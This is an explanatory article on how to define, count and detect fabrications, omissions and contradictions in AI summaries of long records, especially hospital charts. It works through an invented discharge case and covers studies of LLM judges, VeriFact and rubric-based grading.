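# Invented, missing and contradictory content in AI summaries of long records: how to measure, weigh and reduce each

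## Three kinds of error in a summary and how they are counted

Automatic summarization uses a computer to shorten a long text while keeping its important content. Most current systems rely on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a vast body of text to produce and rewrite prose. Hospitals use these models to condense patient charts and draft notes from consultations. Law offices use them on case files, and many workplaces use them to write up meetings. The word *record* covers all of this source material, whether a chart, a transcript or a set of documents.

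People read a summary because they do not have time to read the record, so they cannot easily notice where the two differ. A summary can include something the record does not support (a fabrication), leave out a fact the reader needs (an omission), or conflict with the record (a contradiction).

### An invented hospital stay

A made-up case shows all three kinds of error. A 76-year-old woman comes into hospital with pneumonia. She takes warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, because she also has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can send clots to the brain. On day 4 her stomach bleeds and her doctors stop the warfarin. Before she leaves, a clinician reads the whole chart and writes an answer key, a list of the ten facts that a discharge summary should include. A language model then writes a summary containing eight claims, each a statement that can be checked on its own.

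| Fact in the record that belongs in the summary | What the summary has | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. She came in with pneumonia | The same | Correct |
| 2. She has atrial fibrillation | The same | Correct |
| 3. She received the antibiotic levofloxacin | The same | Correct |
| 4. Her stomach bled on day 4 | The same | Correct |
| 5. A camera examination found a stomach ulcer | The same | Correct |
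| 6. She went home on omeprazole, an ulcer drug | The same | Correct |
| 7. Doctors stopped warfarin on day 4 | Warfarin "continued" | Contradiction |
| 8. She needs a repeat chest scan in three months for a lung nodule | Nothing | Omission |
| 9. She needs a blood count one week after discharge | Nothing | Omission |
| 10. She now walks with a frame | Nothing | Omission |
| (No entry about allergies anywhere) | Penicillin allergy | Fabrication |

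The penicillin allergy is a fabrication because nobody recorded one. The woman may really be allergic to penicillin, but the summary is checked only against the record, and readers who trusted the claim would be relying on a guess.

The warfarin claim is a contradiction because it conflicts with the chart. A claim that conflicts with another claim in the same summary is also a contradiction, called an internal contradiction. If the summary had said in one paragraph that warfarin was stopped on day 4 and listed it among her current drugs in the next, a reader could have noticed the error without opening the chart, but would have needed the chart to tell which statement was correct.

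Whether an unsupported claim counts as a fabrication or a contradiction depends on what the record contains. If a nurse had written "no known drug allergies" on admission, the penicillin claim would be a contradiction. A checker can prove a contradiction with one passage, but to prove a fabrication they must search the whole record and find nothing that supports the claim.

An omission is a fact in the record that the summary should have included but didn't. A chart can hold thousands of facts, and a good summary leaves out nearly all of them, so evaluators must decide how important it is to include each fact before they can count omissions. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that flags errors in medical summaries, counts a sentence of the record as an omission only if it is important and the summary does not cover it. Two clinicians can agree that a summary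 leaves out the patient's walking frame but disagree about whether it is important enough to count as an error.

### What studies call these errors

Most research papers use the term "hallucination", but its meaning varies between papers. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an early pair of definitions. It calls a summary hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the source document. An extrinsic hallucination adds material from outside the document, while an intrinsic one misrepresents material from the document. In the paper's example of an intrinsic hallucination, a news article names Sadiq Khan as the likely Labour rival in a race for mayor of London, and one system calls him a "former London mayor". The article neither confirms nor explicitly denies this. "Intrinsic" here describes where the words came from,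 so an intrinsic hallucination need not contradict the source.

*Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023) defines intrinsic hallucinations more narrowly, as claims that contradict the source, such as dating a 2020 earthquake to 2015. It defines extrinsic hallucinations as claims that a reader cannot verify from the source, such as a flood that the document never mentions. For the hospital stay, the warfarin error is intrinsic and the allergy extrinsic under both the 2020 and 2023 definitions. The definitions differ on a claim like "levofloxacin caused the bleeding". The chart mentions both the drug and the bleeding but does not link them, so the claim is intrinsic by the 2020 definition and extrinsic by the 2023 one. In the terms used here, it is a fabrication.

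Researchers also disagree about whether to count additions that happen to be true as errors. Maynez and colleagues had annotators mark one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Between 63% and 72% of each system's summaries contained an extrinsic hallucination, and 17% to 20% an intrinsic one. Those systems are long obsolete, but a more lasting result is that 73% of the summaries BBC journalists had written themselves contained extrinsic material, because a journalist's opening sentence often holds facts that the rest of the article does not repeat. Maynez and colleagues concluded that an unsupported addition is acceptable if it is true and improves the summary, even though over 90% of the hallucinations from their best system were false. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) are stricter. In *HALOGEN*, a benchmark of hallucination in 14 language models, they count any fact that the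 source does not support, true or not. (They reserve the word "fabrication" for errors that no fact in a model's training data explains.) The stricter rule seems right for medical charts and court files, because a reader can't look up an added detail such as a patient's allergy in an encyclopedia, as they could the year of an election.

Neither version of the intrinsic/extrinsic distinction covers omissions, because both classify only text that is present. Under either one, a blank summary would have no errors. *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI* (Hose, Handley and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by whether they arise in a system's input or its output. Hose and colleagues tried the scheme on an ambient scribe, a product that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Across 11 simulated visits they found 66 errors, and 83% of them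 were omissions, which a study of hallucination alone would not have counted.

The output side of the scheme has four classes, which Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, spell out with examples from two commercial scribes:

- **Omission**: the note leaves out key information, such as which ear the doctor examined. This matches omission as defined above.
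- **Addition**: the note contains inappropriate or irrelevant information. One note had a patient taking a drug for flare-ups that the patient had not mentioned. Fabrications fall here, but so can material that is merely beside the point.
- **Wrong output**: the note gets something wrong, such as linking the wrong test with the contrast dye. Most contradictions fall here.
- **Irrelevant or misplaced text**: the content is correct but does not suit its clinical context. This is none of the three errors, since the record does back the claim.

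Misplaced text is still hard to classify. Suppose the summary of the hospital stay had listed the repeat chest scan under "past history", where nobody looks for future appointments. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of three commercial scribes, counted a fact as present wherever it appeared in the note. Other annotation schemes it describes require the fact to be in the right section and would count the scan as missing. The four classes handle contradictions even less well, because "wrong output" groups them with other mistakes and has no separate place for a note that contradicts itself. Some newer instruments do separate them. The study protocol *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* lists omissions, hallucinations and contradictions as distinct categories, and counts discrepancies between sections of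 one document as contradictions.

### Support, coverage and F1

Two fractions, support and coverage, describe the hospital summary. Support is the share of the summary's claims that the record backs, here six of eight, or 0.75. Coverage is the share of the facts in the answer key that the summary includes, here six of ten, or 0.60. In statistical terms, support is claim precision and coverage is claim recall.

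Each fraction is easy to push up by itself. A summary consisting only of "she came in with pneumonia" has perfect support. Pasting in the whole chart gives perfect coverage. The hallucination score of Ravichander and colleagues is the share of claims without support, in effect one minus support, and has no term for coverage, so it would reward the one-line summary. Researchers therefore often combine the two fractions in an F1 score, their harmonic mean:

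F1 = 2 × support × coverage / (support + coverage) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 = 0.67

F1 is a harmonic mean, so it stays close to the lower of support and coverage. The one-line summary has support 1.0 and coverage 0.1, so its F1 is 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.55.

When each correct claim matches one fact in the key, the formula simplifies to twice the number of correct claims divided by the number of claims plus the number of key facts, which here is 12/18, or 0.67. The score depends only on these three counts, so very different summaries can score the same. A summary with five claims, all correct, omits half the key facts and scores 10/15. A summary with all ten key facts and ten invented claims scores 20/30, which is also 0.67. A hospital might accept the five-claim summary if its doctors also read the chart, but it could hardly use one in which half the claims are made up.

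F1 also doesn't depend on which claim is wrong or missing. Deleting the false allergy from the original summary raises the score to 12/17, or 0.71. Deleting the warfarin claim instead raises it by the same amount, although a family doctor who believes that claim may keep a woman with a bleeding ulcer on a drug that makes bleeding worse. Adding the missing chest scan raises F1 to 0.74, and so does adding the walking frame.

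Contradictions also count twice. The warfarin claim lowers support because it is wrong, and it lowers coverage because the summary lacks the true fact, that warfarin was stopped on day 4. Coverage is 0.60 because the summary omits three facts and contradicts a fourth. Only separate counts of fabrications, omissions and contradictions show this difference.

### The unit of counting

Even a simple error rate depends on its denominator. In the hospital summary, 2 of 8 claims are wrong, so the error rate is 25% per claim. The rate per summary is 100%, because the only summary contains an error. The three omissions are 30% of the answer key, but only 0.5% of the chart if the chart has 600 sentences and each omitted fact takes up one.

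The same thing happens in real data. When Bedi and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 to label a sample of hospital records, it marked 279 sentences as omissions. That is 15% of the sample's 1,808 sentences, and 49% of the 574 it had marked as important.

The step from sentences to documents makes the largest difference to a headline. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, report hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences of AI-written clinical notes. That sounds close to negligible. But a doctor signs a whole note, and their notes averaged about 29 sentences. Take a note of 30. Each sentence is clean with probability 1 − 0.0147 = 0.9853. If errors strike sentences independently, all thirty are clean with probability 0.9853^30, about 0.64, so the chance of at least one hallucination is

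1 − (1 − 0.0147)^30 ≈ 0.36

or more than one note in three. At 100 sentences the same rate gives 77%.

The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful, because they tend to cluster in the same notes. Biro and colleagues counted 127 errors in 44 notes. If those errors had been scattered at random, about 42 of the notes would have had at least one, but only 31 did. Clustering lowers the share of flawed notes below what the formula gives, so 36% is probably somewhat high for an error rate of 1.47%. It is still much closer than 1.47% to the chance that a note contains an error when a doctor signs it.

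This arithmetic removes some of the apparent disagreement between studies. Bedi and colleagues quote published hallucination rates that run from 1–2% to 42%. The low figures are shares of sentences, while the 42% is the share of summaries with at least one hallucinated statement. If each summary has 30 sentences, a sentence rate of 1–2% means that 26–45% of summaries contain a hallucination. The studies differed in many other ways, but the difference in unit alone could account for most of the gap.

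Rates for different errors are also unsafe to compare, even within one study, because they can be shares of different totals. Asgari and colleagues report hallucinations as 1.47% of sentences in the notes and omissions as 3.45% of sentences in the much longer transcripts. The omission rate is a little more than twice the hallucination rate, but there were 191 hallucinated sentences and 1,712 omitted ones, about nine times as many.

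Sentences also vary in how many claims they contain. If both claims in "She is allergic to penicillin and continues warfarin" are false, a count of flawed sentences includes one error, while a count of false claims includes two. Counting flawed documents is even less precise. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot of a scribe in routine clinics, physicians reported whether a draft note had any accidental omissions or hallucinations. That yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish a note with one error from a note with six.

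### Why long records make errors likelier

The most obvious cause of omissions is compression. A summary has a limited length, so the longer the record, the more the writer, human or machine, must leave out and the more often they must judge what matters. Bedi and colleagues ran one model, Llama-3.3-70B, on five kinds of medical text. The omission rate was 9.3% on radiology reports, which the model shortened 1.6-fold, and 61.0% on sets of hospital notes, which it shortened tenfold. Hallucinations changed much less, from 6.6% to 8.5% of summary sentences. Compression cannot be the only cause of omissions, because the texts also differed in kind, and biomedical articles, shortened almost thirteenfold, had a lower omission rate (43.5%) than the hospital notes.

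Related facts are also scattered across the record. In the fictional hospital stay, the admission form lists warfarin, a ward note from day 4 has the order to stop it, and a report on the bleeding gives the reason. A correct line about warfarin needs all three. A model that draws on the admission form alone writes "continued", which is wrong even though every word it used was in the chart. Details about different people get mixed up in the same way. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, one note attributed a grandmother's cancer to the patient's mother.

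Repetition makes scattered facts harder to weigh. Clinicians often copy yesterday's note into today's, and Fox and colleagues cite earlier research that put duplicated text at 54% to 78% across successive notes in hospital records. An outdated medication list can therefore appear a dozen times and its correction only once. Repetition also makes omissions harder to count. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of automatic checkers, found that 32% of the facts present in its clinical notes appeared in more than one place. If such a fact is missing from the section where it belongs but mentioned in passing elsewhere, two reviewers may count it differently.

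Facts in a record can also change. A record grows over days or years, and the people who write it seldom go back to delete what is no longer true. A suspected diagnosis gives way to another, or a witness corrects an earlier statement. This happens even within one conversation. In a consultation that Fox and colleagues used for their audit, the clinician proposed a thumb splint, immediately withdrew the idea and chose a wrist brace, but notes from two of the three scribes recorded the splint as fitted. The clinician had mentioned the splint, so the scribes did not invent it. To get it right, a system has to track which statement came last and whether it cancelled an earlier one, and there are more chances to make a mistake in a longer record.

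Finally, the model may not receive the whole record. Every language model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take in at once, and developers often send less than the limit to save time and money. They may cut off the oldest or newest pages, run a search that picks out passages likely to matter, or summarize the record in pieces and then summarize the summaries. Even a capable model can't recover a fact lost at this stage. If the lost page held a correction, the summary contradicts the full record. Without the day-4 note, for example, "warfarin continued" is a sensible reading of what remains.

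### LLM judges

Checking summaries by hand is slow, so many studies use an LLM judge, a language model that grades or flags another model's output. The judge's prompt normally contains the record, the summary, an instruction about what to look for and a format for the answer. For the hospital stay, the instruction might be to answer yes or no to whether the chart supports every statement in the summary. A narrower prompt would present only one claim to check, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". Ravichander and colleagues check individual claims by prompting a model to break a summary into independent facts, after which a model decides whether the source supports each fact. On 100 such facts, its decisions matched the researchers' own 91% of the time.

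Fox and colleagues describe three choices in setting up any simple judge. It can be instructed to check only whether the record supports the note, or also whether anything important is missing. It can answer yes or no, or give a score from 0 to 10. The user can ask once, or ask several times (eight in their tests) and combine the answers. Asking again can be useful because the verdict sometimes changes. Their judge returned the same verdict on the same note 93.2% of the time. Bedi and colleagues use graded labels instead. Their judge labels each summary sentence five times as supported, partly supported or unsupported. These labels count as 1, 0.5 and 0, and the sentence's score is their average.

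To turn scores into flags, somebody has to pick a cut-off, for example by sending every summary that scores 7 or lower to a human. The cut-off determines both the share of flawed summaries that the judge flags and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of error-free summaries that it flags. Neither rate means much without the other, because a judge that flags every summary catches every error but saves nobody any work.

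## Checking what the summary says for invented content

Most automatic checks for fabrication test a summary claim by claim, as Ravichander and colleagues do. When the record is long, a search tool first finds the passages most relevant to each claim, and the LLM judge compares the claim with them. In the hospital stay example, the judge would compare "she is allergic to penicillin" with the chart's entries on allergies and drug reactions, and would find nothing to support it.

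*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker of the same name, built at Stanford for hospital charts. It tests the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that recounts the stay, against the patient's other notes, which it also splits into short statements. In its best configurations, it retrieves 50 of these statements for each claim, and the judge is Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. The judge labels a claim "supported" if the chart fully backs it, "not supported" if the chart backs only part of it or contradicts it, and "not addressed" if the chart does not mention it, and gives a reason for the label. The penicillin allergy would be "not addressed" and the continued warfarin "not supported".

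These labels are harder to apply than they sound. Chung and colleagues show VeriFact's verdicts on a summary about a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. VeriFact marked 27 of the 30 claims as supported. It marked "intubated due to worsening septic shock" as not supported, because the nursing notes gave a procedure as the reason, and the claim that he arrived vomiting as not addressed. It also marked a history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, as not supported. The stated reason was that the retrieved notes did not mention cardiomyopathy, so by VeriFact's definitions the label should have been "not addressed".

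### Splitting the summary into claims

Splitting sentences into claims lets a checker label each part of a half-true sentence separately. "She is allergic to penicillin and went home on omeprazole", for example, may be right about the allergy and wrong about the drug. Chung and colleagues tested both units, dividing the same summaries into 4,182 sentences or 9,108 claims. Clinicians agreed with each other more often about claims than about sentences (88.5% against 84.7%, for summaries written by a model). Splitting also left less text that couldn't be checked. Nearly 20% of the sentences in doctors' own summaries were fragments, instructions, questions or statements too vague to be true or false. When a model rewrote the same text as claims, the share fell to 0.4%.

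Claims can lose their context when a summary is split up. One model-written summary listed several tests, including a chest X-ray, CT scans and a heart ultrasound, which together showed no sign of heart or lung disease or of an infection around the eye. The splitter turned part of this into the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye, but a heart ultrasound cannot examine the eye. Splitting can also separate a pronoun from what it refers to, or drop a word that expresses doubt. "It was stopped on day 4" could match any drug stopped that day, and "she may have had a small stroke" could become "she had a small stroke".

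A verdict on a short claim can also leave the error unclear. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an article in which police investigate Philips but let it keep trading, and a summary that says the police ordered Amazon to cease operations. Rejecting the summary's claim does not show whether the company, the order or both are wrong. Peisakhovsky and colleagues therefore asked models to describe each error in words. The best of the four models they tested, all from 2025 or earlier, reached an F1 score of 0.67.

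The splitter also affects the error rate, because it determines the total number of claims. Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024), in *FACTEHR*, had four models split 2,168 clinical notes and found that some produced 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as others. The hospital summary has two false claims out of eight, or 25%. If another splitter broke the six correct claims into 16 smaller ones and left the false ones whole, the rate for the same text would be 2 in 18, or 11%. Error rates are therefore comparable only if they are based on claims from the same splitter.

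The averaging method also affects the result. Ravichander and colleagues calculate the unsupported share for each summary and then take the mean, so an unsupported claim counts for more in a short summary than in a long one. If one summary has 1 unsupported claim out of 2 and another has none out of 18, their method gives 25%, while pooling the claims gives 5%.

### Finding the right passages in a long record

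The judge checks each claim only against the statements the search retrieves. If the search misses the one line that supports a true claim, the claim looks invented. In VeriFact, the number of retrieved statements affected the judge's agreement with clinicians more than any other setting. Agreement was still rising at 50 statements, the most the researchers' hardware allowed. Searching the patient's whole history also worked better than searching the latest admission alone.

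VeriFact treats every statement in the chart as true, so retrieving more text doesn't help when that text is out of date. If a search returned several outdated medication lists along with the one order to stop warfarin, the judge could approve "warfarin continued". Chung and colleagues got no better results from sorting the statements by date than from sorting them by relevance, although dates should help in such cases. They suspect that the judge made little use of information about time.

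Current models can often read the whole record at once, which removes the search. *LongNovel* (2026) tests this on summaries of fiction. Each of its 600 test cases pairs a summary with 16,000 to 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of a Chinese or English story, and half of the summaries contain errors. Models are scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed summaries they catch and the share of sound ones they pass, so guessing gives 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.755 on the shortest texts to 0.670 on the longest, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.785 on the shortest and 0.830 on the longest.

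The same benchmark also tested retrieval, which matches small pieces of each summary to pieces of the story. At 64,000 tokens, retrieval lowered DeepSeek-V3's score from 0.68 to 0.51, close to chance, but raised GPT-5.2's slightly, from 0.81 to 0.83. A likely reason for the drop is that a summary passed only if every piece passed. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of sound pieces and its mistakes are independent, a sound summary of 20 pieces passes with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. Splitting a summary into more pieces therefore requires more accurate judgments of each piece.

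### What judges let through

A judge with the right passage still needs a rule for partly supported claims. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), models had to support their clinical claims with word-for-word quotes. When the quotes had to support the entire claim, between 33.8% and 79.0% of the quoted claims passed, depending on the model. When partial support was enough, the great majority passed for most models. A support rate therefore means little unless readers know how partly supported claims were counted.

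Judges also miss small changes. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims that an automatic judge had accepted and found five wrong. Adjusted for how the sample was drawn, the estimated error rate among all accepted claims was 3.2% (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). None of the five errors was an outright invention. One answer, for example, gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170. A second judge helped find such errors. Of the accepted claims it disputed, 27.3% were wrong, compared with 2.2% of claims picked at random. A hospital that can check only some claims by hand should start with those the two judges disagree on.

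Peisakhovsky and colleagues found that model judges tend to approve facts that are true but absent from the source, apparently because the facts match what the models learned in training. If an article mentions only "Mr Adams" and the summary supplies his correct first name, the judge may approve the name even though the article never gives it. The same can happen with a patient's record. Many people with atrial fibrillation take a drug against clotting, so a summarizer that guessed "takes an anticoagulant" would often be right.

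Gonehal, Wen and Novey, in *The Hallucination Dependence Index*, point out that a support rate does not show whether a model read the record or made such a lucky guess. They run the same prompt with different evidence attached and measure how much the evidence reduces hallucination. If 40% of a model's claims were unsupported without the chart and 10% with it, the chart would have reduced hallucination by three quarters.

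Human annotators also miss errors. Peisakhovsky and colleagues built their test from summaries that other annotators had already marked. They asked a model to suggest further errors and reviewed its suggestions by hand. This raised the total from 1,627 errors to 2,131, and 128 of the 500 summaries marked as error-free were found to contain an error. Some of a checker's apparent false alarms may therefore be real errors that the annotators missed.

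### How closely VeriFact agrees with clinicians

Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a research database of records from a Boston hospital. Each patient's stay had two written accounts, one by the original doctor and one by Llama 3.1 70B. Three clinicians from a pool of 25 labelled each statement, which took 1,618 hours, and the majority label became the reference. If all three differed, further doctors settled the label. The 2025 preprint reports 13,290 statements. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) describes the final dataset, which has 13,070.

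In the preprint, VeriFact matched the reference for 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of claims in the model-written accounts. HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) reports 93.2% agreement for the later version in the journal *NEJM AI*, compared with a highest agreement among clinicians of 88.5%. Based on a similar gap, the preprint's abstract concludes that VeriFact probably checks facts better than the average clinician.

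I.e., the comparison sets agreement with a majority against agreement between two individuals, and that makes the conclusion too strong. A vote cancels out individual slips, so anyone competent will match it more often than they match one colleague. Suppose that the three clinicians split two against one on a share *b* of the claims and agree on the rest. In a split, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so

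(1 − b) + b/3 = 0.885, which gives b ≈ 0.17

When the three clinicians split, two are in the majority. If b is the share of claims on which they split, the average clinician matches the majority label on 1 − b/3 of all claims, or about 94%. This slightly overstates how well clinicians do, because each one's own vote counts toward the majority. It still suggests that VeriFact is about as good as a clinician at this task, and not clearly better.

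High overall agreement can also hide poor detection of unsupported claims, because most claims in the model-written accounts were supported. If the verdicts on the man with the infected bile duct are right, a checker that approved everything would have been right about 27 of 30 claims. Even clinicians, compared in pairs, agreed only 34.0% of the time on claims in the model-written accounts that at least one of them had marked "not supported". If every such claim had split the clinicians two to one, the figure would have been 33.3%, so few of these verdicts can have been unanimous.

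VeriFact was weakest at choosing between its two negative labels. One of the best configurations never applied "not addressed", the label closest to fabrication, to the model-written accounts. Merging the two labels raised agreement on the doctors' accounts by 10 to 15 percentage points, to about 79%. Those accounts were harder to check partly because MIMIC-III holds mainly intensive-care notes, while the doctors had also seen other notes and spoken to the patients. A true statement could therefore have no support in the database. The same problem would arise if a clinician added something from memory to an AI draft before running the check.

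### When the summary draws a reasonable inference

Suppose a patient describes burning stomach pain after meals and has taken ibuprofen daily for six months without food. The doctor never names a diagnosis, but the AI-written note lists "likely peptic ulcer disease". In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), from the medical AI company Augnito, measured how much the hallucination rate depends on whether such claims count as hallucinations. They generated notes from 100 consultation transcripts and checked them under two rules. The mean hallucination rate was 35.2% when the judge rejected anything not directly stated, and 9.1% when it accepted paraphrases and the inferences a trained clinician would draw. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%.

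Inference does not explain the whole drop. The literal judge also rejected some rewording, such as a medical term used in place of the patient's everyday phrase, which hardly anyone would call an invention. The lenient judge had a database of medical terms and was instructed to label a claim a hallucination only as a last resort. Although their averages were similar, the judge and the annotators may have rejected different claims.

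Vachhani and colleagues argue for the lenient rule because they see interpretation as part of writing a clinical note. A developer who trained a model to lower the literal count could teach it to leave out sensible diagnoses. Their rule still rejects any drug, dose or test that has no equivalent in the conversation. But AI scribes are known to invent examination findings, and the rule accepts stock phrases such as "in no acute distress" if the patient's vital signs are normal, even if nobody made that observation.

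The case for strict checking is that later readers may mistake a model's inference for fact. *Quality, readability, and information fidelity of large language model–generated versus physician-authored informed-consent*, a comparison of consent documents, identifies the main risk as plausible medical inferences presented as established facts about the patient. Someone who reads "peptic ulcer disease" a year later can't tell whether a doctor diagnosed it or a model inferred it.

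For emergency patients, *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction* counts conditions, drugs, measurements and procedures with no match in the record as unsupported, but allows common inferences such as anemia from a low hemoglobin result. It also allows hypertension to be inferred from raised blood pressure, which is more doubtful because pain or fright can raise blood pressure in someone without the chronic condition.

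A judge could avoid much of this dispute by labeling inferred claims separately, which would let a study report the rate under both rules. Which rate matters more depends on the reader. A doctor who has just seen the patient can confirm or delete a suggested diagnosis in seconds, but someone relying on a summary of a long chart usually can't, so the strict rule suits summaries of existing records better.

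### Why a checklist misses added falsehoods

Many evaluations start from a rubric, a list of criteria that an LLM grader uses to award points. Most criteria describe something a good answer should contain, as the answer key does for the hospital stay. The summary earns six points out of ten on that key with or without the false penicillin allergy, because no item concerns penicillin. It would also still earn the point for "went home on omeprazole" if it listed a hundred times the right dose. A rubric can deduct points for errors, but its author has to foresee them.

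In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens with answers to medical questions. They had OpenAI's o3 answer questions from three benchmarks, and had a second model insert one error into a copy of each answer. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, fabricated evidence and missed contraindications (reasons not to give a treatment). Software checked that the rest of the answer had not changed, and an LLM judge confirmed that the error could affect care. Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 of the pairs, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The researchers then graded both versions of each answer with its benchmark's own rubric.

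On all three benchmarks the most common result was a tie. Farrow and colleagues summarize the results with a measure called paired AUROC:

AUROC = share of pairs in which the original scores higher + ½ × share of ties

A value of 1 means that the original always scores higher than the flawed copy, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The best of the three benchmarks, HealthBench, reached only 0.599. A value of 0.60 could mean that the original scored higher in 30% of comparisons, the flawed copy scored higher in 10%, and the other 60% were ties. On HealthBench, the original scored higher most of the time for only three of the 13 error types. Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the errors that rubrics detected least often, although clinicians strongly agreed that these could change care.

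Rubrics did better when a criterion named the specific fact that the error had altered. In a separate test on pairs of correct and hallucinated answers, Farrow and colleagues removed the fact-checking criteria from detailed rubrics. AUROC on the hardest pairs fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. Adding a criterion for each known type of error also helped, and the grader caught 90.6% of fabricated evidence. But it then often flagged real studies as fabricated, especially ones published after its training data ended.

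Checking claims one by one recovered many of the errors that the rubrics had missed. Farrow and colleagues took 380 tied pairs, split the answers into claims and searched for outside evidence on each. The checker isolated the inserted error as a claim in 88.7% of cases and flagged 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% overall. It also flagged something in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those flags may be correct, but clinicians would soon ignore a checker that raised flags so often. Checking a summary is easier in one respect, because the checker compares claims with a fixed record and does not have to search for evidence elsewhere.

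Claim checking has the opposite weakness. It tests only what the summary contains, so it misses omissions. *LongNovel*'s eight error types range from wrong names and numbers to invented events, and none is an omission. *LongNovel* uses graded scores partly to keep judges from mistaking an oversimplified summary for a hallucinated one, and if a model rejects a summary for leaving out minor details, that counts as a detection error. This is reasonable in a test of false content, especially because LLM judges tend to flag missing details even when told not to.

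## Checking what the summary leaves out

To find an omission, a checker has to start from the record. The simplest way is to give an LLM judge both texts and ask whether the summary lacks anything important. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox and colleagues, August 2026) is a large test of such judges that uses notes from medical consultations. Fox and colleagues work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems. One of the judges they tested comes from Composo's product, and they designed one of the two methods that did best. They released the test notes, prompts and judgments, so other researchers can check the results.

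### An answer key built from the transcript

A test of omissions needs a reliable answer key. Researchers often score the AI's note against the one a clinician wrote after the same consultation. Fox and colleagues audited 98 such clinician notes from two public collections of mock consultations, PriMock57 from the UK and ACI-Bench from the US. Every note differed from its own transcript in some way that could affect care or understanding. The notes averaged 10.7 such discrepancies each in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench.

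Missing facts were the most common problem. Some notes also turned a doctor's guess into a firm diagnosis. If notes like these were used as the answer key, a fact that an AI scribe recorded but the clinician left out would be scored as invented, while a scribe that also left it out would lose no points. The exact counts depend on a strict audit by a single model, and PriMock57's notes are short by design. But even if half of the discrepancies were trivial, the notes would still be poor answer keys.

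The researchers built a fact sheet for each consultation from the transcript alone. A model listed the facts a complete note should contain, with a supporting quote for each. Three further checks were for unsupported facts, for trivial or missing facts, and for information that could not have come from the transcript. The first version failed on a third of the PriMock57 recordings, partly because it recorded garbled speech as definite facts. After several corrections, the failure rate fell to 7%.

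They tested the method on consultations they had scripted themselves, for which they already had handwritten fact lists. It recovered 646 of 650 facts, but its lists were much longer, with about 42 required facts per consultation compared with 24 in the handwritten lists. A second pass kept only the facts whose absence would make a note deficient, which brought the averages down to between 25 and 33. That is still a higher standard of completeness than most clinicians would apply to their own notes.

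### Agreeing on which facts matter

Each fact also needed a severity grade, and at first the graders hardly agreed. Two models gave the same grade to 66% of 171 details that a scribe could easily get wrong. That sounds reasonable, but two graders who both call most details critical will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

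A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Here kappa was 0.18, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 59% agreement:

(0.66 − 0.587) / (1 − 0.587) ≈ 0.18

Raw agreement is often much higher than kappa. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites an audit of 21 judge models in which the gap was 33 to 41 percentage points.

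Fox and colleagues then wrote a rubric with three grades. A fact is critical if getting it wrong could change care or create a safety risk, supporting if the error would only weaken the record, and peripheral if the error would have no plausible consequence. In the hospital stay example, the repeat chest scan would be critical, because if the summary left it out, nobody might follow up the lung nodule. With the rubric, kappa rose to 0.66.

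The rubric does not account for all of that rise, because the second comparison also used a different pair of models and 683 details. In a comparison closer to the original, kappa with the rubric was 0.50 to 0.56, which is still a large improvement. The rubric also made the models' grades more severe. One model rated 64% of details critical with the rubric and 51% without it. When the two graders disagreed, the researchers used the lower grade.

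### Notes with one fact removed

The researchers corrected the clinicians' notes until they matched the fact sheets, then made copies that each contained one deliberate error. This produced 500 pairs of a correct note and a flawed copy. The flawed copy omits a fact in 298 pairs and adds or alters one in the other 202. The main test used 495 of the pairs, including 293 with omissions.

Removing a fact proved difficult because notes repeat themselves. Of 126 attempts to delete every trace of a fact, only 71 passed a check by other models. Usually the fact still appeared somewhere, or the note no longer read naturally. The researchers therefore also made partial deletions on purpose, and sorted the omissions by how much of the fact survived. If the missing fact were the repeat chest scan, the three levels would look like this:

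- **Complete removal** (150 pairs): the note never mentions the scan.
- **Fragment** (86 pairs): the note mentions the lung nodule, but not the scan or its date.
- **Restatement** (57 pairs): the scan is missing from the follow-up plan, but a sentence under another heading still says that she needs one in three months.

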